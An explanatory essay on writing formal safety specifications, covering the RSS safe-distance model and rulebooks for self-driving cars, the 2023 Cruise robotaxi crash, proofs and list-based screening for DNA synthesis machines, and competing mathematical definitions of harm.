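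Someone still has to choose the numbers that go into the formula, and a companion document from IEEE (2025) gives guidance on how to do so. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took them from recorded traffic. This is better than guessing, but some driver will eventually brake harder than anyone in the recordings. Even so, publishing the numbers lets regulators and rival engineers dispute specific values.

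Mobileye still uses RSS, which its *AV Safety* page lists among the company's technologies. The page also reports that in May 2026 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for cars that drive without human supervision under set conditions. In June, Mobileye announced plans to run its own driverless taxis, as Vimal (2026) reported in *Mobileye to launch own robotaxi service in US from 2027*. Researchers also use RSS for other purposes. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies it to the spacing of small aircraft over cities. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate difficult test situations for self-driving cars, but replaces the standard distances, which are too cautious for that purpose, with smaller ones based on physical limits.

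### Ranking rules that conflict

The safe distance is one rule among many, and sometimes a car can't obey them all. If an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop in time, the car may have to cross a solid line to avoid it. A specification that forbids both the collision and the crossing is then impossible to satisfy, and it gives no guidance on which rule to break.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting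 somebody will at least slow down as much as possible. Energy is only a proxy for harm, since the same blow does more damage to a head than to a leg.

A rulebook ranks these rules. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", so the car crosses the line to avoid a collision. The ranking can be incomplete, which leaves manufacturers free to decide where the order doesn't matter.

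The order of the rules can matter a great deal. In one experiment, the researchers gave a car's planning software false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking limited, so it was bound to hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planned path led into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault above those caused by others, the planned path stayed in the car's lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road at a higher speed.

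Censi and colleagues say that the second ordering captures the idea behind RSS. It also shows that avoiding blame and reducing injury can require different actions. They think engineers should not make such choices alone, and want national regulations to set the most important priorities after public debate. Their own cars used about 15 rules within a limited area. They estimated that about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", would be needed to fully cover the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore.

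### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses an investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next, and advises readers to assume that the investigation shows the company in the best possible light.

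The light turned green, and a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against the signal. The pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked the way. The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph. Two seconds later the pedestrian fell into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. The car was doing 18 mph and barely slowed before the impact. It ran over the pedestrian and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Investigators found no hardware or software failure.

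Different written rules apply to different moments of this crash. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5 to 13 mph because its software predicted that the lane would be clear in time. California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman thinks the car may have broken this law. The RSS distance might have allowed the acceleration, since with the table's 4 m/s² values, a car at 13 mph needs only about 10 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. The legal rule is more cautious, but a programmer would have to decide what "necessary" means.

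By the same calculation, the car would have needed about 16 metres when the pedestrian fell into its lane, and it had 6.5. It also had a green light, so it would not be at fault under RSS's basic distance rule. It would be at fault under the fifth rule, because the investigation found that braking at that moment would have avoided the impact. But the car had been losing track of the pedestrian since just after the Nissan struck. The event also broke the usual assumptions about how people move. In one RSS example, a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², which is reasonable for somebody walking but not for somebody thrown by a car. Even after the crash, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that a manufacturer should not be the only judge of what is reasonably foreseeable.

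The dragging is the clearest case. RSS forbids a stopped car from setting off while the situation is dangerous, and that covers a person under the wheels. The rule would not have helped, because the software had registered a side collision and did not detect anybody underneath, even though one of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout.

A cruder rule would have worked better: after any collision, stay still until a remote operator has looked. The car would only have needed to detect that it had hit something, which it did. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. But pulling over was also a safety measure, and Cruise had faced criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. A car hit on a railway crossing should not wait for an operator. Engineers would have to rank "stay still" against "clear the road" in advance, as in a rulebook, and list the exceptions.

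### Specifying the whole car

All these rules depend on the car detecting what is around it, and nobody can define in logic which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggest that engineers specify the behaviour of the entire system instead. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This requirement does not refer to cameras or neural networks, and an engineer can check it by measuring distances.

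It also provides a way to test perception without defining correct perception. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit that runs the perception software as part of a complete simulated system and looks for violations of the system's specification. A recognition error then matters if it leads the car too close to something, so misreading an advertisement probably doesn't matter. The Cruise crash gives the approach some support. Just before the impact, the software no longer classified the pedestrian correctly, but it braked anyway because it had detected something in the road ahead.

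The example needs more work before it can serve as a specification. Another driver can violate the minimum distance by steering towards the car, so the rule needs something like RSS to separate the car's failures from other people's. "Every object" also includes a plastic bag, and a car that brakes hard for a bag may be hit from behind. If engineers exempt bags, or allow more room for a child than for a lamp post, the car must again distinguish between kinds of objects.

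A proof would also need a premise about perception, because the specification concerns real distances but the car acts on measured ones. W must include a statement such as "the sensors report every object within 100 metres, and locate it to within one metre". This is much easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian, and engineers can test it against recorded drives. But *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS can't guarantee that a car will keep its distance from a vehicle it has not detected.

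Seshia and colleagues want designers to find assumptions that the car can check while driving. Checking is practical for some assumptions, such as those about the speed of nearby traffic. It is much harder for the car to check whether a sensor has missed something, unless another sensor has detected it.

Mobileye's 2017 design relies on this kind of redundancy. Three separately built subsystems each judge whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if each subsystem makes a dangerous error with probability *p* per hour, by missing a danger or reporting one that isn't there, the majority is wrong with probability at most about 6*cp*², where *c* measures how much more often two subsystems fail together than chance would predict. If *c* is close to 1, the combination can reach an error rate of one in a billion hours when each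 subsystem's rate is only about one in 100,000, which engineers can test for with recorded drives. If two subsystems fail together a hundred times as often as chance predicts, the bound at that same subsystem error rate is 60 times the one-in-a-billion target.

They argue that different sensors fail for different reasons. Fog, for example, affects a camera but not a radar. The Cruise crash suggests that sensors can also fail for the same reason, since the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors at the moment of impact. The pedestrian's legs were still visible to a camera, but a majority vote among three subsystems ignores a danger that only one of them detects.

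## DNA synthesis machines: specifying what is harmless to humans

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA from a sequence that a customer sends in. The sequence is written in four letters, one for each of DNA's chemical building blocks, and the machine joins the blocks in that order. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and medicines and for routine biology, but some sequences could help someone make a pathogen, a microbe that causes disease. Advocates and critics of formal verification both often use this machine as an example. Engineers can measure the speeds, distances and brakes in a self-driving car's world model, but a world model for synthetic DNA has to describe what the DNA would do inside living things.

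### Three rules for one machine

Much of the argument comes from people having different rules in mind. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would make only what was "provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. In the 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, suggest a narrower rule as an easy early target: synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Companies that screen their orders today do less than either rule would require. They compare each order with a list of sequences of concern and hold back any order that resembles an entry.

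| Rule | What somebody must know to apply it |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness: everything the machine makes is safe for humans | How any possible sequence could affect human health, however people use it |
| Listed pathogens: the machine cannot make certain pathogens | Which sequences would produce a working version of each one, including altered versions |
| Resemblance: no accepted order resembles an entry on a list | The list, and a way to measure resemblance |

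An engineer could prove today that a program applies the resemblance rule to every order, because once somebody has chosen the list and the measure of resemblance, the rule only compares strings of letters. A specification of harmlessness would be much closer to what people want, but it requires a world model that nobody has.

The listed-pathogen rule is hard to state precisely. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) examined the problem for the US government, which restricts access to a list of named pathogens and toxins called select agents. A pathogen's name doesn't specify how much of its genome must be present for a sequence to count as that pathogen, or how similar each part must be to the original. A committee can simply choose both thresholds, and a computer can then classify sequences by them, but finding out whether a particular sequence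 would produce a working pathogen still requires experiments.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues give a worked example with a much broader rule. The machine must reject sequences that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or anything else that might damage health, and must accept sequences with potential benefits. No machine can satisfy both requirements as written, because a vaccine developer may need part of the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The example also describes an AI that keeps the risk of harmful applications below a set bound, which would remove the contradiction but require somebody to calculate the risk.

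### Simulating a human body

In a critique of formal verification, Dickson takes the harmlessness rule literally and argues that nobody could check it. Dickson writes that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect a person would require simulating the virus and the entire body together over a number of years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, perhaps the most advanced cell simulation at the time. It was a "minimal cell", which is much simpler than a human one.

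A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating that many minimal cells for one year would take roughly 10^18 times as much computing, or 60 doublings, not counting the complexity of human cells or their effects on each other. The simulation would also need a starting state. Dickson points out that the fragment of human brain that Google scientists finished mapping in 2024 was about a millionth of the organ, and the mapping produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

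In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that much of the biology is unknown, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is unidentified, and that biologists recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles but have little idea what it does. A proof that DNA is safe for humans would therefore need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The figure is rhetorical, but unknown biology is a real obstacle to such a proof. Engineers who know a car's braking only roughly can assume the worst value in a range, but they can't set a range for a mechanism that nobody has discovered.

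A commenter on Dickson's critique agreed that simulating a body is impossible but called the argument a straw man, saying the actual proposal was to check narrower questions and quoting the listed-pathogen rule from Dalrymple and colleagues. This objection is only partly fair. Dickson did not address that rule, but the worked example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper covers anything that might harm health, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves wrote "provably safe for humans".

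Omohundro has since given a different account of what they meant, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. They were not proposing that a computer should work out which sequences are safe, Omohundro writes. They assumed a "whitelist" of approved sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board for instance, and the machine would only have to refuse everything else. The 2023 paper doesn't mention such a list, but the rule is easy to state:

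Every sequence the machine makes is on the approved list.

This fourth specification is in some ways the best suited to proof. It needs no measure of resemblance between sequences, and the machine refuses by default any sequence that nobody has considered. The board can also limit the list to sequences with a long record of safe use.

A machine that can make only the sequences on an approved list can make nothing new. Even a sequence of 100 letters has 4^100 possible versions, about 10^60, so any list people could write would leave out almost all of them. This restriction might suit a factory that makes the same few products every day. A research laboratory would have to ask the board about each new design, and the board would have no proof that the design was harmless either.

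### Ruling out entry into human cells

Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a way to prove something about new sequences without simulating a body. Ammann accepts that predicting how often a particular person will cough after catching a virus would take impossible amounts of measurement and computing. Guaranteeing that the virus cannot infect anybody should take much less. A virus reproduces only inside cells, and its proteins have to interact with proteins on a cell's surface to get it in. Ammann would therefore check the following condition:

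For every protein *p* that the virus's genome encodes and every protein *m* on the surface of human cells, *p* cannot use *m* to bring the virus into the cell.

Each check involves only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the checks would have to model 30,000 pairs, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating trillions of cells. Ammann presents this as a sound over-approximation, since it treats every virus that can enter a cell as dangerous, even if it would do no harm inside. It would therefore block some useful gene therapies, which rely on getting genes into a patient's cells.

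This is the most concrete reply to Dickson, and it shows that we can prove safety without predicting the whole course of an illness. It also addresses a serious danger, since a virus that can't enter human cells can't spread between people by infecting them. But it errs on the side of caution only for viral infection. Toxins can injure people without any virus entering a cell, and many bacteria cause disease from outside the cells. The National Research Council warns that sequences of concern can come from anywhere in biology, including plants and humans. A virus that infects only crops or livestock would also pass the test.

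Advocates could add separate rules for toxins, bacteria and so on. Each rule would need its own world model, and advocates would also have to assume that the rules together cover every route to harm, which no proof could establish. The pairwise check relies on a similar but narrower assumption, that viral entry always involves only one viral protein and one human protein, when several may act together.

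A proof also needs a bound on the program's error. Suppose the program scores each pair for how readily it would allow entry, and entry is impossible when the true score is below a level *θ*. If the program's score is never wrong by more than *ε*, the machine can safely accept an order whose scores are all below *θ* − *ε*. Tests on known proteins can show that the average error is small, but *ε* has to hold for every protein that anybody might order, including proteins unlike any in the tests.

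Current tools do not come close to supplying that bound. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that AI predicts the static shapes of proteins accurately but is still poor at predicting how they move and change shape. The best evidence about cell entry comes from adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They are one of the few groups with good data linking a virus's sequence to the human cells it enters. Researchers still find it hard to predict how a change to the sequence will alter which cells the virus enters, so they rely on repeated rounds of laboratory testing. A guarantee for arbitrary viruses is a long way off, because prediction is unreliable even for these well-studied ones.

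Large numbers of pairs also make false alarms a problem. Suppose the check wrongly flags one harmless pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent. An order for a single harmless protein, compared with 3,000 surface proteins, would then be blocked with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%.

For a harmless virus with 10 proteins, the figure is 95%. To block only 1% of harmless single-protein orders, the check could make no more than about one false alarm in 300,000 pairs. These numbers are illustrative, but a larger safety margin *ε* would raise the false-alarm rate. The false alarms would add to the orders that the rule blocks by design. Ammann acknowledges that the rule would block many orders by design, because useful drugs also bind to proteins on human cells.

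Ammann proposes following the entry test with a search for antibodies. Scientists would build a collection of antibodies, each able to neutralise one of the flagged proteins, and the machine would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody could work. Hospitals could make the antibodies on site, and a monitoring system would check environmental samples for the threats. This would let through many of the useful sequences, but the safety claim would depend on antibodies working in patients, the monitoring detecting an outbreak, and hospitals producing enough doses in time. Ammann says the plan is too hard for current capabilities and offers it as an illustration of what faster AI progress might allow.

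In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build a sound over-approximation that still lets useful actions pass, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. The entry test would suit such a project because researchers could run it on known viruses and count the dangerous ones it missed and the harmless ones it blocked.

### Predicting hazard from a sequence

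The National Research Council's committee had faced almost the same question in 2010. Government advisers wanted to know whether a rule based on predicted properties, such as the ability to cause disease, could replace the list of select agents. The committee concluded that it could not, then or in the foreseeable future. It ranked prediction problems from easiest to hardest: a single protein, a group of proteins working together, a whole organism in controlled conditions, and two or more organisms interacting in their natural environment. Infection belongs to the hardest category. The committee wrote that the only reliable predictor of a pathogen's hazard was "actual experience with it".

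It also doubted that the question had a yes-or-no answer. A microbe may be deadly but spread poorly, or spread easily but cause only mild illness, so any line between dangerous and harmless is partly a policy choice. The government's list is based partly on public perception, economic damage and the availability of treatments, none of which can be read from a genome.

The National Research Council thought reliable prediction might be decades away, possibly more than a century. That estimate predates modern AI, and some of the committee's other judgements have not lasted. It considered designing entirely new pathogens essentially infeasible, and in 2025 the National Academies still said that existing tools could not design a self-replicating virus. But in August 2026 the *New York Times* reported on AI-designed viruses that do not exist in nature (Zimmer, 2026). The researchers had taken precautions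 to prevent their model, Evo, from generating viruses that threaten humans.

This progress helps less with proving safety than with designing sequences. A designer needs only a few of many candidates to work and can test them to find out which do, but a proof of harmlessness has to be right about every sequence the machine accepts.

A shortage of data is another obstacle. The National Academies point out that protein-folding models learned from several hundred thousand structures that laboratories had measured over decades. For the virus that causes Covid-19, scientists have collected more than 15 million genome sequences, but they have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics partly because a proof checker can test each step immediately, and biology has no such checker. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*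 (2025) argues that laboratory tests are too slow and expensive to keep up with what AI models generate, and that even dramatic improvements in prediction would not guarantee security.

A good world model would also be dangerous. The 2010 committee observed that a program that accurately recognises the genome of a dangerous pathogen could help somebody design one. It therefore advised against any research programme aimed solely at predicting the hazards of select agents. This danger conflicts with one of the main attractions of formal verification, that outsiders can inspect the specification and the world model. Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A supplier could use one to show that an order had passed the check while keeping the details secret. But outsiders can't judge the accuracy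 of a world model they can't see, and for DNA the world model is the part that most needs checking.

### List-based screening in 2026

In practice, suppliers use resemblance to a list as a proxy for danger. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized a virus, which alerted companies to the risk. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software for DNA suppliers to use voluntarily.

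Using a list of dangerous sequences as a proxy for harm can produce both false positives and false negatives. Some sequences match the list but pose no known risk, and the US government's 2024 screening framework let suppliers exempt them, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Other sequences may be dangerous but missing from the list, which can include only what people already know or suspect to be dangerous. A 2025 study in *Science* tested list-based screening against proteins that AI had redesigned and led to improvements in the screening.

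Even a correct match to a hazardous sequence does not show that an order should be refused. Research on treatments for infectious disease often requires hazardous material, and the sequence is the same whoever orders it. Suppliers therefore screen customers as well as orders. A rule about sequences alone cannot replace customer screening, which depends on evidence about people and their reasons.

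On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main provisions:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
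- Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the US standards agency, NIST, has verified.
- NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test suppliers with simulated attacks.
- Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

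The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers by combining two bills before it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that AI companies and biotechnology developers were among those who asked Congress earlier in 2026 to make screening mandatory. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares them with the American one.

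People who work on screening set targets that fall short of a formal guarantee. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. They also want legitimate customers to get genetic material cheaply and easily, which would be hard to combine with a check as cautious as Ammann's.

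Formal verification could still strengthen this system. The requirement for benchtop machines is close to the gatekeeper that Omohundro describes, and it has the same simple form as the rule about valid credentials:

For every sequence *s* that the machine makes, a verified screener has authorised *s*.

Engineers could try to prove that the machine's software obeys this rule, and that the screening software flags every order that resembles a listed sequence more closely than the threshold allows. With tamper-resistant hardware, the first proof would hold no matter how capable the AI that submitted the order was. Biologists and officials would still have to decide which sequences to list and how close a resemblance should count, and revise both decisions as they learn more.

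## Formal definitions of harm

A list of dangerous sequences and a minimum distance between aircraft are each a proxy for harm in a single field, and the RSS definition of causing a crash covers only crashes. Some researchers have tried to define harm itself with a formula that could apply to any action. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues call one such definition an "appealing starting point" for a safety specification that engineers could verify against a world model.

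The formulas develop the philosophical idea that an action harms somebody if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "otherwise" means.

### Two treatments that each leave 80 patients alive

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. For 100 patients, the results are:

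| | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | – | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | – | 0 | 10 |

A program that only counts survivors can't distinguish between the treatments. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment A because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

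To calculate the bottom row, a program needs a causal model, a set of equations that give the outcome from the action and background facts about the patient. With such a model, it can keep the patient the same, change the action and calculate what would have happened. In this model, half of the patients are robust enough to recover unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment A, and 20% are allergic to treatment B. An untreated patient lives if robust. A patient on A lives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on B lives if not allergic. Treatment B therefore harms the patients who are both robust and allergic. If the two traits are independent, that is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 in 100 patients.

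The general formula also needs a utility *U*, a number for how good an outcome is for the person, and a default action to compare with. For one person,

harm = max(0, *U*(outcome under the default action) − *U*(actual outcome)),

averaged over the possibilities if the model leaves the default outcome uncertain. Benefit is the same with the two terms swapped. The average gain from an action over the default is always its benefit minus its harm, which is 30 − 0 for treatment A and 40 − 10 for treatment B. To make a program prefer A, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty of *λ* times the harm from the utility. With *λ* = 1, A scores 80 and B scores 70.

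The measure can be useful when the model is small. Richens and colleagues applied it to a published statistical model of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level cut the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

But a clinical trial can't supply the causal model. A trial of the two treatments would find 50, 80 and 80 survivors, but it wouldn't show whether a patient who died on B would have survived without it. B harms nobody if all the allergic patients would have died anyway, and 20 if they would all have recovered. The trial results fit any figure from 0 to 20 for either treatment, so the difference between 0 for A and 10 for B comes entirely from the assumptions about the three traits. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make this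 a central objection to counterfactual definitions. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the true model is unknown, which is a sound over-approximation. In this example the upper limit is 20 for both treatments, so the formula no longer favours A.

A verifier would need four inputs:

| Input | In the example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Three independent traits | Scientists, partly from experiments and partly by assumption |
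| Utility | 1 for survival, 0 for death | The patient, or somebody deciding for the patient |
| Default | No treatment | Whoever writes the specification |
| Limit on harm, or penalty *λ* | *λ* = 1 | A hospital, regulator or owner |

Taking these four inputs as premises, an engineer could prove that a program never chooses a treatment whose expected harm exceeds the limit.

A program with a harm limit of zero could treat nobody and let 50 patients die, because the default action never causes harm compared with itself. A penalty for harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment saves 45 patients who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived, leaving 85 alive. With *λ* = 1 it scores 75, which is lower than treatment A's score, so the program would choose treatment A and five more people would die. Some doctors might defend that choice, since "first, do no harm" gives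 special weight to deaths that the doctor causes.

### A definition based on causes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also use a causal model and a utility, but they replace the default action with a default utility *d*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. In their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
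- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without the event. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test that Halpern developed, in which the analyst may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. In a later paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), they add an amount:

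harm = max(0, min(*d*, *U*(better outcome)) − *U*(actual outcome)),

using whichever alternative gives the largest result.

Beckers and colleagues find that treatment A harms 16 patients in 100 and treatment B harms 20, where Richens and colleagues found 0 and 10. The figure for A is higher because Beckers and colleagues compare A with B as well as with no treatment. Of the 20 patients who die on A, 16 (80%) are not allergic to B and would have survived on it. The figure for B is higher because they count everyone B kills, including patients the disease would have killed later.

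Both groups agree that A is less harmful. But a specification that allowed a treatment to harm at most 10 patients in 100 would permit both treatments under one definition and forbid both under the other. Richens and colleagues object that doctors do not normally call a medicine harmful to a patient merely because another would have worked better.

### Cases that test the definitions

Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise can miss harm when one cause pre-empts another. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by this comparison the heart attack did no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so it counts as a cause of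 death and as harm. Richens and colleagues get the intuitive answer in such cases by leaving one causal path out of the comparison. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they measure the effect of Alice's theft on Bob but ignore the fact that it stopped Eve from robbing him.

The problem is relevant to autonomous weapons. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it, so under the simple comparison the drone harmed nobody.

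**Failing to benefit.** Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would call this harm. Under both definitions, the default rules out harm because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would change, and keeping the clubs would count as harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal model and the utilities are the same in both places.

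**Preventing something worse.** A stationary vehicle blocks a self-driving car's path, and there is too little time for the driver, Bob, to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a mild injury instead of a severe one. Beckers and colleagues classify this as harm but not as "strict harm", because the alternative in the model, doing nothing, would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as a third option, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict depends on which options the modeller lists, and the modeller for a real car would probably work for the manufacturer.

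Richens and colleagues compare two cases of this kind. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. They judge that Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second, although both have the same causal model. No formula that uses only the model and the utilities can reproduce both judgments. A person must decide in each case whether to count only the direct effect of Alice's action or its total effect.

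Beckers et al. and Richens et al. have each found cases where the other's choice of default gives a strange result. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and a patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. Beckers et al. point out that if the default action is to follow the guidelines, there was no harm. Richens et al. reply that the default is only a baseline, and that "no treatment" is the natural one here. In their own example, a thief takes money from Bob, and a sympathetic colleague then gives Bob the same amount. If the default utility is what Bob had at the start, the theft did no harm, because he ends up with that much again.

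In these exchanges, each side can usually recover the intuitive verdict by choosing a suitable default once they know the case. A specification has to fix the default in advance for every case the system may meet, and neither group offers a general rule for doing so. Beckers and colleagues consider the flexibility a strength. Two people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient can at least see that they disagree about the default. This helps in a courtroom or an ethics committee, and in a narrow field a regulator could choose one default for everybody, such as the current standard treatment. But an AI system that acts in many fields would need many defaults.

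Using a different comparison for each decision causes trouble too. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet caused illness:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
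| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weaker drugs, 1/6 recover without side effects |

They rank the outcomes from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, resistance to weaker drugs, latent infection, recovery with side effects, and full recovery. Under this ranking, strong antibiotics are better than leaving patients untreated for at least half of them, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But leaving patients untreated is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A program that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many people as it harmed would keep switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and back to no treatment.

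The circle appears because the program counts the people harmed without weighing how badly they are harmed, and compares each option with the previous one. Richens and colleagues avoid it by comparing every option with a single default and weighing the harms. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop the comparison between individual outcomes and call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility, which a trial can measure. But both treatments in the first example leave 80 patients alive, so average utility can't explain why doctors prefer A.

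Beckers and colleagues also show that checking whether their definition is met is computationally intractable in general, because the number of alternatives and fixed facts to consider grows too fast. They expect the models needed in practice to be small, which is plausible for a dispute about one car crash but less so for an AI system with continuous choices and thousands of relevant variables.

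### Young's argument that every specification is incomplete

These disputes might mean only that nobody has found the right formula yet. Robin Young of the University of Cambridge argues that there is none to find. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), the truth about whether something is harmful is a random variable *O*. Its entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain somebody is about *O* before seeing any specification. The mutual information I(*O*; *S*) measures how many of those bits a specification *S* supplies. Young's theorem states that if H(*O*) is greater than zero and harm is external to the specification, then

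I(*O*; *S*) < H(*O*).

Someone who knows the whole specification will still be unsure whether some things are harmful. More data or a better learning algorithm would not remove that uncertainty.

Young derives this from the externality of *O* and the data processing inequality, a standard result implying that processing data can't add information about its source. For example, a specification learned from 1,000 judgements about harm can't contain more information about harm than those judgements do. But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal. If a law defined "harm" as whatever appears on a published list, a specification that copied the list would contain all the information needed to identify harm. The strict "less than" therefore depends on the assumption that harm is external, meaning that no specification settles what it is. That assumption is close to the conclusion. It may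 well be true, and the disagreements about tips and euthanasia support it better than the algebra does.

Even if the theorem is true, it does not rule out a cautious specification that forbids more than harm. Suppose a system can take 100 equally likely actions, of which 10 are harmful. Compare two specifications:

| Specification | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | I(*O*; *S*) / H(*O*) |
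|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids 30 actions, including all 10 harmful ones | 0 | 20 | 41% |
| Forbids 9 of the harmful actions and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 83% |

Both specifications are incomplete in Young's sense. The first doesn't show which of the 30 forbidden actions are harmful, but every action it allows is safe. Young proposes the ratio in the last column as a measure of how well a system is aligned with human values. The second specification scores twice as high, even though it allows a harmful action. The ratio counts all information about harm equally, but a safety specification only has to be right about the actions it allows.

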